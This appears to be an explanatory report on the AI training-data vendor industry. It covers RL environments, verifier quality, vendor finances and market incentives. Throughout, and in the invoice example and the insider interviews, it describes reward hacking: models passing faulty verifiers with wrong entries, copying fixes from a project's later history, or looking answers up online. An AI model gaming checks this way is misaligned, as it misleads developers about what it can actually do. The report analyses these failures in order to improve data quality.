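# Does the Growing AI Data Industry Deliver Better Training Data, and How Do Bad Data Feed Reward Hacking?

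## What AI data companies sell and what "quality" means

AI data companies, or data vendors, sell AI developers training material for their models. This was once mostly labelled pictures and short written answers. It now also includes the judgement of lawyers, doctors and engineers, and simulated workplaces in which a model practises office work. Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Turing are among the larger vendors, and their main customers are companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The trade has grown fast. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion.

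Buyers, vendors and researchers disagree about whether the quality of this material has kept pace with spending. Poor quality can do more than waste money, because developers increasingly use what they buy for training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. A mistake in the scoring can teach the model to cheat.

### From labels to environments

The older products are finished examples. A worker marks the cars in a photograph, or writes a good answer to a question, and the developer trains a model to reproduce the label or answer. Preference ratings came next, in which an annotator reads two or more chatbot replies and picks the best one. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody says the crowdsourcing of written answers and ratings for language models began around 2020. By 2024 demand was moving to highly paid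 specialists, and since 2025 it has moved towards material for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a sales application. A task is one instruction to carry out there, together with a verifier that scores the result. The verifier can be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a script, a second model that applies a list of criteria (a rubric), or a reward model, which developers train on human preference ratings to predict what people would prefer. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI and found that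 some call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of many.

A written answer is a training example, so a buyer can read and judge it before training starts. An RL delivery contains no such examples. The model generates them during training by trying the task repeatedly, and the verifier determines which attempts training will strengthen, so the verifier is part of the data. Even a buyer who has checked that every instruction is clear knows little about what the model will learn, because that depends on how the verifier scores attempts the model hasn't made yet. Preference ratings fall between the two, because a reward model trained on them also scores replies that no annotator saw.

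### One invoice, from order to weight update

Suppose a developer finds its model weak at bookkeeping and orders 2,000 tasks on supplier invoices. In one task, the model must enter invoice number 5518 from Halden Paper, for $1,240 and due on 30 April, in a company's expense system. Barber and Denain's interviewees name this kind of work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as one of the main areas of growth.

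The developer specifies the application, the kinds of invoice, the form of the verifier and the difficulty. Difficulty is relative to the model being trained. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and the task may be impossible. Foody looks for tasks that a model fails on the first try and solves once or twice in sixteen. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, so Foody wants a low pass@1 and a clearly higher pass@16. Barber and Denain heard that prices typically range from $200 to $2,000 per task. Foody gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000 and says that some large developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

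The developer could also do the work itself. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's team has software agents plan an office's files and databases, fill them in, repair the inconsistencies, and then write tasks and rubrics to match. If the developer buys instead, the vendor needs bookkeepers, who know how invoices go wrong, and engineers, who build a working copy of the expense system. They fill the copy with suppliers, purchase orders and some months of old entries, ideally as untidy as a real ledger, with problems such as two suppliers having nearly the same name. Foody says that for a legal environment, Mercor had lawyers write up a scenario from a real project and outline all the files that would belong to it, and that models helped produce the files.

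The developer receives a software package. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. Their employer, the vendor Surge AI, built it around a fictional retailer of computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records (customers, orders, warranties, company policies), 23 tools that a model can use to search or change them, and a set of instructions, each with a rubric written by experts.

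The invoice task also needs a verifier, which can be a script. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, provides notation for the inputs such a script can use. T is the instruction, E₀ the starting state of the environment, τ the model's attempt (its messages and actions in order) and E_f the state afterwards. The verifier V receives some or all of these and returns a verdict. Verifiers for business software often compare the states before and after the attempt. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) query the application's records before and after the attempt and do not check the steps in between. The test system returns to a fixed snapshot before each task so that one attempt cannot affect the next.

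A careful script for invoice 5518 would read the database and require exactly one new entry, with the right supplier, number, amount and due date, a status of "awaiting approval", and no other change in the ledger. The expense system's messages are a poor substitute for this check. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes this problem in its finance tasks. In one variant, the first posting of an invoice returns the word "submitted", but only the ledger and the journal entries show the true state.

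Now suppose the script checks only that some new entry for $1,240 is awaiting approval. A model could pass by entering the amount under the wrong supplier, with an invented invoice number. This is a false accept, a wrong result that the verifier rewards, and a task is hackable if an attacker can find at least one. A model that passes this way is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the task's author meant to require. The opposite fault is a false reject, a correct result that the verifier fails to reward. A script that requires "Halden Paper Ltd" when the system's supplier list has "Halden Paper Limited" would produce one every time.

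Inspection should catch both faults, and some of it is routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two automatic checks that the developer Reflection required for tasks carried out through typed commands. The reference solution, meaning the known correct answer or change supplied with the task, had to score 1.0 in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to score 0.0 in all five. The hurried invoice script passes both checks, because a correct entry contains $1,240 and an idle model adds no entry. Its flaw shows up only when someone looks for it, so Reflection also built an adversarial agent, gave it a catalogue of known hacks and told it to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. The team threw out every task on which the agent succeeded. According to Foody, Mercor runs the model ten times on a task, scores the attempts, and has people and automated checkers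 examine whether the scores fit the goal.

During training in Mehta and colleagues' set-up, the model makes 16 rollouts of each task, each in its own copy of the environment. Suppose that for invoice 5518, three rollouts enter the invoice correctly, two make up a supplier and pass anyway, and eleven fail. A procedure such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each rollout against the others of the same task. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the five passing rollouts more likely. Because the two false entries get the same score as the three correct ones, the update strengthens them just as much.

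The cycle repeats on a very large scale. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks from a pool of nearly a million tasks, or roughly a hundred attempts per task. Unlike a mistake in a written answer, which is one bad example, an error in a verifier can affect every attempt at the task, and the model adapts to the error as it trains.

### The argument as a chain of claims

Critics of the industry tend to run several claims together, and they stand or fall on different evidence:

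1. Spending on training data, and the volume of it, have grown fast.
2. Useful quality has grown more slowly.
3. RL magnifies the defects.
4. Growth in data can therefore add to reward hacking.

Its recent proponents include Sean Cai, who writes about the data market and is building a business in it, and Auriel Wright, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), Cai argues that quality does not rise in proportion to quantity. Cai's essay *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* blames vendors that put volume first. Wright argues in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that a faulty environment teaches a model the wrong lessons, because in RL the model creates its own training data.

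The first claim is the easiest to accept. By Foody's figures, Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and the pace was still accelerating. The second claim is harder to establish, and some evidence contradicts a sweeping version of it. Reflection's team, which bought tasks from vendors, took others from public collections and generated more in-house, calls the vendors' tasks high in quality and difficulty, "but expensive". Mehta and colleagues trained an open model, GLM 4.6, for a single pass over 1,000 tasks from their computer-parts retail environment, and its success rate on unseen tasks rose from 25% to 37%. It also improved on outside tests unrelated to computer parts. Surge sells such environments and so has an incentive to publish a success, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors ship mostly junk. If quality lags, it does so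 in the average delivery or in the extra deliveries that fast growth brings.

Claims 2 and 3 are also independent of each other. If quality lagged but RL did not magnify defects, developers would only be wasting money. If RL magnified defects but vendors delivered hardly any, the effect would be small. Even if both claims hold, the fourth also requires that the additional defects get past the developer's own inspection and that enough of those that do are false accepts. Reflection started from several million candidate tasks and kept nearly one million, so what vendors ship can differ greatly from what a model trains on. False rejects can also do damage. Reflection's team found verifiers that accepted 3.51 m/s as a match for a reference answer of 3.5 m/s on one occasion and refused it on another, so the same correct reasoning was only sometimes rewarded. This inconsistency makes training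 noisier but does not by itself give the model a way to exploit the verifier.

### Three meanings of "quality lags"

The word "quality" covers several properties. Foody says that customers generally mean realism and the accuracy of the verifiers. Reflection's team uses a narrower and stricter definition, "tasks that have zero noise in their rewards". This requires that the instruction is complete and not misleading, that the verifier rewards only real solutions, and that the same answer always gets the same score. The team treats difficulty separately. A task can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a realistic expense system may come with a hastily written verifier script.

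"Quality lags" is ambiguous in a further way, and people who use the phrase can mean any of three things.

*Average quality is flat.* The most natural reading of the complaint is that the share of sound tasks in a typical delivery is no higher than it was a year or two ago. An auditor could test this by sampling successive deliveries and counting the defects. Even if the share is flat, the number of sound tasks can grow. A vendor that triples its volume while holding the share at 90% delivers three times as many sound tasks.

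*Net useful output grows more slowly than spending.* Net useful output is the training value of the sound items minus the damage done by the defective ones. It can lag behind spending even while average quality improves, if prices rise faster than quality.

*Quality falls behind what stronger models need.* An unchanged task can become less useful as models improve. Once a model enters invoices correctly every time, it has nothing left to learn from invoice 5518. Reflection's team saw this within one training run, where its model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start and about 70% at the end. For this reason, Cai calls data about the most depreciable asset there is. Stronger models also find flaws in verifiers that weaker ones missed, so a verifier that was safe last year may be hackable now. Reflection's team therefore treats some aspects of quality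 as specific to a model, and it removed tasks when a training run revealed new hacks in them. Good verifiers also become harder to write. Foody says that a model cannot reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong, which is why Mercor still needs people who can do the work better than the model.

On this last reading vendors could improve every year by any fixed standard and still fall behind.

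### Net useful output

A small formula makes the second reading precise. Let N be the number of items delivered and q the share of them that are sound. Each sound item has training value v, and each defective item does harm h, measured in the same units. Then

**net useful output = N[qv − (1 − q)h]**

If v = 1 and h = 2, one defective item cancels the benefit of two sound ones. A delivery of 10,000 items, 90% of them sound, then has a net benefit of 10,000 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7,000. If the vendor delivers 30,000 items a year later but only 75% are sound, the net benefit is 30,000 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 7,500, an increase of about 7% from three times the volume.

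The extra 20,000 items account for this. They include 13,500 sound items and 6,500 defective ones, so they are 67.5% sound, and that is barely enough to do any good at all. A delivery helps only if qv is greater than (1 − q)h, which means that q must exceed the break-even share

**h / (v + h)**

With these values, the threshold is two thirds. Below it, every further delivery of the same kind makes the model worse, even if it is free. At $1,000 per item, a price in the middle of the usual range, the first delivery costs about $1,430 per unit of net output. The additional 20,000 items cost $20 million and add 500 units, or $40,000 per unit.

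Both v and h are illustrative. No one has measured them for the market as a whole, and the result depends heavily on h:

| Delivery | Sound items | Defective items | Net output if h = 2 | Net output if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 items, 90% sound | 9,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,800 |
| 30,000 items, 75% sound | 22,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 21,000 |
| 30,000 items, 90% sound | 27,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 26,400 |

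If a defective item does little harm (h = 0.2), the larger and sloppier delivery is still worth more than twice the smaller one, and a buyer would be right to take it. The case against fast growth therefore holds only if h is large, which depends on how RL works.

h is probably not zero, because a useless task still consumes computing time. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate this cost for the near future in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 rollouts per task, each of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 each time a developer trains on the task, or $2,400 over five uses, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. All three work for Mechanize, which sells expensive, carefully built tasks, so the conclusion favors their business, but the arithmetic is easy to redo with other assumptions. The estimate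 leaves out the effect of whatever the model learns from a bad verifier, which may be the larger part of the harm.

The formula makes three other simplifications. It gives all defects the same h, though a task that nobody can solve mostly wastes computing time, while a hackable one can teach the model a bad habit. It values the ten-thousandth invoice as much as the first. And it treats q as fixed, although a developer can raise it by inspecting the items. Suppose the developer checks the 30,000 items and throws out 80% of the defective ones, along with 10% of the sound ones by mistake. That leaves 20,250 sound items and 1,500 defective ones. With h = 2, the net output is 17,250, more than double the figure without inspection. If a vendor's quality falls, the main effect may then be that the developer spends more on checking, with little effect on the model.

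## Industry finances and incentives

### Revenue and valuations

The fullest public figures are Mercor's. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. A Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), wrongly gives the 70% as year-on-year growth, which was much higher. Revenue for all of 2025 works out at about $361 million, and less than half of that came in the first six months because the company was growing throughout the year. Half-year revenue therefore more than tripled.

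Newer numbers are run rates, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Foody put Mercor's run rate above $2 billion in June. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Mercor* that the rate was $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025 and $34.6 million a year before that. Run rates tend to overstate a growing company's revenue, but these do so only slightly. If the rate had climbed steadily from December to June, revenue for the half-year would have been about $690 million, not far above the $614 million in the documents.

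Most of this money goes to the experts. Sacra says Mercor pays 60 to 70% of its gross revenue to contractors. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company forecasts 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At a 33% margin, a $3 billion run rate gives Mercor about $1 billion a year in gross profit, so its $20 billion valuation in November is about 20 times that profit. The November round raised $750 million and doubled the company's October 2025 valuation. Part of the money bought shares from employees, and Riley notes that Mercor has not said how much.

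About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. This figure is hard to reconcile with Cai's remark in the AI Engineer talk that an "incredibly large amount" of Mercor's and Handshake's revenue now comes from ordinary businesses. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but for now it depends on a few very large customers.

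Figures for other vendors are less complete and measure different things. Handshake's figures come from a podcast interview with its chief executive, Garrett Lord, which Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) summarizes. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese market, gives figures for Surge, Scale and the Chinese startup UniPat. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers Snorkel, and *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) covers a French company that sells real company records for training agents.

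| Company | Reported figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Revenue of about $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Scale AI | Valuation above $29 billion, when Meta invested | 2025 |
| Handshake | About $1 billion a year from AI work, of which it keeps about $300 million | August 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | $350 million raised at a $3.5 billion valuation | September 2026 |
| UniPat | In talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation | September 2026 |
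| OOAK | Run rate above $100 million, on $3.7 million of seed funding | December 2026 |

Valuations are the weakest evidence here, because they reflect investors' hopes. UniPat was less than a year old at the time of its talks. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* is about a company with just $30 million in orders. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese market is six months to a year behind the American one. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

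Less is public about what the buyers spend. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Cai gives a far larger number, "maybe" $10 to $15 billion a year per lab for old-fashioned annotation alone. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly $4 billion a year that Mercor and Handshake together take in from all their customers. Cai may be counting work that labs do in-house, but he doesn't explain the figure in the talk.

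None of this leaves much doubt that spending has grown fast.

### What the money buys

Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though Barber and Denain heard of rare cases where complicated software tasks cost $20,000. Environments cost extra. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts often total six or seven figures per quarter. Prices in China are similar. Huxiu reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work.

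Revenue depends on price and quantity, and quality affects only the price, which also depends on much else. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use, so the same task, with the same verifier and bugs, can bring in $500 or $2,500. A vendor can also increase revenue without making new tasks by selling one dataset to several customers. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that the company builds some datasets for a single lab and delivers others to several, which spreads the cost of experts and review.

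Mercor's accounts allow a rough check on what its customers are paying for. Second-quarter revenue must have been between about $307 million (half the first-half total, since sales were rising) and $424 million (the remainder if first-quarter sales held at December's rate). Two thirds of that, divided by the 2.5 million hours that Foody says experts worked in the quarter, is between $80 and $115 an hour, which is consistent with Sacra's figure of more than $85 an hour for average earnings. Mercor's revenue therefore mostly reflects how many expert hours its customers bought and the price of each hour, and a lawyer's hour costs the same whether the verifier it produces is sound or hackable.

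Growth in revenue is therefore compatible with quality that rises, stays flat or falls.

### Would expert buyers keep paying for bad data?

An obvious objection is that AI developers would be unlikely to keep buying bad tasks, especially at more than three times last year's rate. They are highly expert customers, and they can test a vendor's tasks by training one model on a sample of them and another without it, then comparing the two. The objection relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people choose to pay for, when they have alternatives, is evidence of what it is worth to them.

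Developers can build tasks themselves instead of buying them, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had been doing "substantially more" of this. They can also switch vendors easily, since a lab typically uses 20 to 30 of them, according to Cai. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on data purchases, run ablations (training with and without a dataset) and blacklist suppliers that deliver very poor data. Such customers would probably have noticed if most of what they bought was worthless, so the objection seems decisive against that version of the complaint.

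It is much weaker against the claim that quality has grown more slowly than spending. A buyer can be satisfied with a purchase and still get very little from the last part of it. In the earlier example of 30,000 items, an ablation that compared the full delivery with nothing would support renewing the contract, but it would not show that the last 20,000 items had added hardly any of the benefit. To find that out, the developer would have to compare the full delivery with the first 10,000 items before placing the next order.

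Testing is also slow and expensive. The essay *Minding the Data Quality Gap* argues that the only definitive test of an environment is whether training in it produces good behaviour, and that one round of specification, production, checking and feedback can take months. By Mechanize's estimate of computing costs, a single pass over 2,000 tasks costs about $960,000. Buying those tasks at $500 each costs $1 million, so testing them through training nearly doubles the total cost.

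Even then the result may be unclear. If the developer tests both models on 500 tasks and each succeeds about half the time, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about three percentage points. A single comparison could not reliably detect a real improvement of two points. Repeating each task many times would help but cost more. Actual training runs also mix material from many vendors, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whose tasks helped or hurt the model. Large developers can overcome these problems for a big contract, but it is doubtful that they do so for every small one.

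Many of the contracts are small, ranging from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. At some labs, individual teams or even researchers make their own deals, and Anthropic has tried many startups. OpenAI buys through a central data team. A first order from one curious researcher shows only a willingness to try the product. Repeat orders are better evidence of satisfaction, but vendors' published figures don't separate them from first orders.

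Another common reply is that labs are too rich to care. Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's $1 billion for environments with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. For a buyer this large, leaving expensive hardware idle for lack of tasks may be worse than buying some bad tasks.

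This reply is weaker than it looks because bad tasks also use up hardware. Adding Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for computing over a task's lifetime, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The second task is ten times the price but needs to be only 1.7 times as useful to be the better purchase. Rich buyers should therefore be willing to pay much more for quality. If they often buy cheap tasks anyway, it is probably because they can't tell which expensive ones are worth the money.

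### Data that wear out

Developers also place repeat orders because they use up what they buy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Huxiu points out that every skill Handshake teaches a model removes some of the company's future demand, although Lord expects each new generation of models to need more complex tasks. Huxiu's report on the Chinese market says that a vendor that has delivered data for one branch of law must move on to another, because the developer won't buy the first again.

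Some spending on training tasks only replaces those that have gone stale, so net investment is smaller than gross investment. If a developer has 100,000 useful tasks and half go stale each year, it must buy 50,000 useful new ones a year to maintain its stock. If it doubled its purchases to 100,000, it would have 150,000 useful tasks at the end of the year. Vendors' revenue would have doubled, but the developer's stock would have grown by only half. The stock would grow less if stronger models made tasks go stale faster.

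A training task can go stale because the model has learned the skill, which makes it a good purchase, or because the model has found a way to cheat and the developer drops the task, which makes it a bad one. The developer orders more tasks in both cases, so the vendor's revenue looks the same.

Some training materials also stay useful longer than others. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, so the software may stay useful longer than any set of instructions written for it. Huxiu reports that a developer may rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000. Cai argues that the only lasting source is a working business that keeps generating new decisions, and that a defunct startup's files are a one-time supply. Vendors still buy such files. The Chinese firm Humanlaya looks for bankrupt companies that had around 100 people at their peak,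 whose emails and work records it can use to simulate an office.

### Hidden quality

Revenue can't show whether data quality is keeping up with the industry's growth, but there are economic reasons to expect it to lag. The best-known comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. The seller knows whether a car is sound and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave, the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

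Tasks could follow the same course. For example, a careful task might cost $1,500 to make and be worth $2,000 to a developer, while a careless one that looks the same costs $300 and is worth $400. If half the tasks on offer are careful, a developer who can't tell them apart would pay at most $1,200 for a task, which is less than a careful one costs to make. Careful tasks remain profitable only if they make up at least 69% of those on offer. Below that share, good vendors cut corners or leave, even though developers would have paid them enough to stay if they could identify careful work. The required share is higher if careless tasks harm training.

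*Minding the Data Quality Gap* describes human reviewers checking thousands of samples by hand, first at the vendor and again at the buyer, because neither trusts the other to catch every problem. The essay compares this with the American grain trade before 1857, when elevators mixed good wheat with diseased wheat because there were no standard grades. It also argues that the largest companies are unlikely to fix the problem, because developers keep their evaluation methods secret and vendors would rather avoid direct comparison. Cai accuses "everybody" in the industry of selling exercises invented by hired experts as if they were records of real work.

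But Akerlof's market collapses because buyers cannot punish a bad seller, whereas data vendors usually want repeat orders. Suppose a vendor sells 2,000 careful tasks a quarter at $2,000 each and earns $500 on each, or $1 million in total. Careless work for one quarter would save it an extra $2.4 million. If the developer were certain to notice and never buy again, this would pay only if the vendor expected fewer than two and a half further quarters of business. If the developer noticed only half the time, the limit would be almost five quarters. Better testing and longer relationships therefore both strengthen the incentive to do careful work.

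So the danger should be greatest among vendors with short horizons. Mercor has a lot to lose from a bad reputation, because nine tenths of its revenue comes from a handful of developers who presumably talk to their colleagues. A new firm may have less to lose. The Information's article on the startup boom reports that new firms can go from nothing to $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly and seem to have no lasting advantage over competitors. Fast entry brings in new ideas and lower prices, but it also increases the share of sellers that no buyer has had time to get to know.

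### Paying for what can be counted

The same difficulty appears inside a vendor, between the company and its experts. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable duties draw effort away from the others, so an employer who cares about both kinds may do better to pay a flat wage.

A vendor can count the invoice tasks an author finishes but mostly can't measure whether each verifier is sound. Suppose the vendor pays $300 per accepted task. A careful author who needs three hours per task earns $100 an hour, while a hasty one who needs an hour and a half earns $200. If reviewers reject 30% of the hasty author's tasks without pay, that author still earns $140 an hour. Reviewers would have to reject half of them before the two authors earned the same.

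*Minding the Data Quality Gap* says that contributors are paid per task and that some have used multiple accounts and disguised internet connections to pose as several people. Mercor, by contrast, counts its experts' work in hours. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but an expert can then bill for time spent doing little or let a chatbot do the work. Sacra's profile mentions a Forbes report of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors at Mercor. The company says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money.

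In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on pay can itself lower quality. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children who had been promised a reward drew much less in their free time once the rewards stopped, and judges rated their rewarded drawings slightly lower than those of the other children. Santy and colleagues think data platforms follow a similar pattern, in which pay replaces interest in the work, contributors look for shortcuts, and the platform responds with more pay and tighter control, which erodes interest further. Breaking work into tiny, repeatable pieces speeds it up but also erodes interest.

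Findings about preschoolers' drawings may not apply to lawyers writing rubrics, and the paper offers no measurements from the vendors that sell to AI labs. It also cites several studies in which higher pay did produce better work. It reports that platforms offering whole projects to freelancers tend to get higher quality than those offering seconds-long jobs to a crowd, and the industry has been moving toward whole projects. Santy and colleagues describe a trade-off between quantity and quality that better-designed work can ease. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that vendors can improve quality simply by raising pay, but little reason to think that expert data are worse than what crowd workers produced before.

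Paying experts for work that survives inspection would help, provided that the inspection is hard to fool.

### Too few reviewers, and more to review

A vendor can hire task authors faster than it can train people to review their work. A reviewer of invoice tasks has to know both bookkeeping and how models exploit a carelessly written script. The best authors are the natural candidates, but they stop producing tasks when they become reviewers. For example, if a vendor has 20 reviewers who each work 150 hours a month and 1,000 tasks to check, they can spend three hours on each task. If the vendor triples its output and increases the reviewers to 30, they have an hour and a half per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees also describe quality control as harder to expand than recruitment.

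This kind of shortage should ease when growth slows, because training catches up. Until then, vendors face strong pressure to expand. Huxiu reports Mercor's estimate that vendors have so far supplied only 2 to 5% of the data the leading labs need.

Meanwhile, the tasks are getting harder to check. Huxiu reports rubrics with 40 or 50 criteria, and some with more than 100. UniPat's ExpertEval, a test built from the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts, has about 22 per case. If each criterion has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the rest, a rubric with 22 criteria has an 80% chance of being entirely correct. That chance falls to 61% with 50 criteria and 37% with 100. As rubrics get longer, a vendor that keeps the same standard for each criterion will therefore deliver a larger share of rubrics that contain a mistake.

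This overstates the damage, since one wrong criterion among 50 usually shifts the score only slightly, whereas a wrong check on a one-line script can reverse it. Hard tasks aren't always hard to check, either. Cai cites AI researcher Jason Wei's rule that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier the task is to train on, and breaks it into three questions: whether a checker can split the work into verifiable steps, whether experts agree on what counts as correct, and whether ordinary business keeps producing freshly verified examples. Software does well on all three. Cai says demand has since moved through search and finance to healthcare and law, and that biology and matters of taste will follow. Experts in these fields agree less often about the right answer. The change in the mix of orders could therefore lower the average quality of verifiers even if no vendor became worse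 at writing them for a given field.

Models may do much of the checking themselves. Handshake is developing an automatic grader called Gandalf so that it needs fewer people, and Foody says Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. He doesn't say how much of that goes to quality control. If automated checkers keep improving, the cost of reviewing a task could fall faster than its complexity grows, and the shortage of reviewers would matter much less. As with writing criteria, though, automated checking is limited for work that models can't yet do.

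### Selling the test and the training data

Cai's most specific complaint is about vendors that also write benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare their models. According to Cai, a vendor hires experts, uses a chatbot to help write plausible tasks, and has the experts solve them. It keeps the tasks on which a leading model's answer differs from the expert's, publishes them as a difficult benchmark, and then sells data for raising scores on it. Cai calls this Goodhart's law with a profit motive, referring to the observation that a measure stops being good when people start to aim at it.

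Even if everyone is honest, keeping only the tasks on which the model disagrees with the expert raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts solve 1,000 tasks and get 5% of them wrong, while the model answers 80% correctly. The model disagrees with the expert on 190 of the 950 tasks with a correct key and on nearly all of the 50 with a wrong key. The vendor therefore keeps about 240 "difficult" tasks, of which about 21% have a wrong key. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same procedure keeps about 98 tasks, and half of them have a wrong key. The share of errors rises as the model improves. Having a second expert solve each task without seeing the first answer would remove most of these errors.

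Mercor runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work and also sells training data, which its website lists as "off-the-shelf data" in the same menu. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 cases of Mercor's data ranks first on APEX's corporate law test, with a pass@1 of 26.6%. Mercor also publishes *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. The map is useful to anyone who studies AI and work, and vendors could also use it to decide which tests to write next.

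A high score on the seller's own benchmark is equally consistent with data narrowly fitted to the test and with data and a test that are both good, since the experts who know how corporate lawyers work are the right people to write either. Results on tests written by someone else can distinguish the two explanations, so the gains that Mehta and colleagues found outside Surge's own environment are stronger evidence of good data than those inside it. Cai, who sells evaluation services and so has an interest in the advice, tells researchers to stop letting vendors define what realistic work looks like. A large lab with private tests can follow that advice fairly easily, but a smaller buyer that chooses its data using public leaderboards is much more at risk of buying data that only improve scores on a particular test.

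## What buyers, vendors and workers report

A vendor's revenue doesn't show whether its verifiers work, but the people who order, build and check tasks notice when one fails. Some of them have talked about these failures, though they usually have something to sell or a grievance against an employer, and they hardly ever give numbers.

### Interviews with eighteen insiders

The widest set of testimony comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They had calls with nine people and received written answers from nine others. All 18 were anonymous and worked at startups that build environments, at the leading AI developers or at newer, smaller labs. Barber and Denain report what people "consistently" said but give no counts, so the interviews are good evidence of what insiders worry about but give little indication of how many share each worry.

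Reward hacking was a top concern. A researcher at one of the newer labs said a model can cheat on a coding task by searching for the answer online or by looking at later versions of the code. Task writers often start from a real project, restored to the point just before someone fixed a bug. If they leave the project's later history in the folder, the model can copy the fix. The researcher called resistance to this kind of cheating "the minimum", and the founder of a vendor said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

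One vendor's founder said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. That claim flatters the company, since it implies that the firm would rather lose a sale than ship bad work, but a researcher at a newer lab described much the same problem. The researcher said it is hard to find people who can oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't having a chatbot do it.

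The harshest comment came from a lab researcher, who said that "everyone" vibe codes copies of websites, meaning that they let a model write the software and barely check it, and that many environments are useless as a result. Buyers have a motive to criticize their suppliers, though an anonymous remark in a newsletter is little help in negotiating prices. A buggy copy can do more damage than a buggy task, because one copy often supports hundreds of tasks. If the calendar on an imitation travel site is broken, every task that involves a date is suspect.

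### How a software fault becomes a wrong lesson

Auriel Wright's June 2026 article gives the clearest account of what such bugs do to a model. Wright has spent about five years reading models' attempts at tasks and says faulty environments are very common, but gives no figure. Wright has a buyer's interest, since AI developers benefit if vendors pay for more testing. The newsletter that published the article was also seeking data buyers and sellers to attend its conference.

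In one of Wright's examples, a sales agent trains in a copy of a company's customer records system. A bug in how the copy caches recent answers makes it return information that is minutes old when the system is busy. The agent makes sensible decisions based on the old information, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

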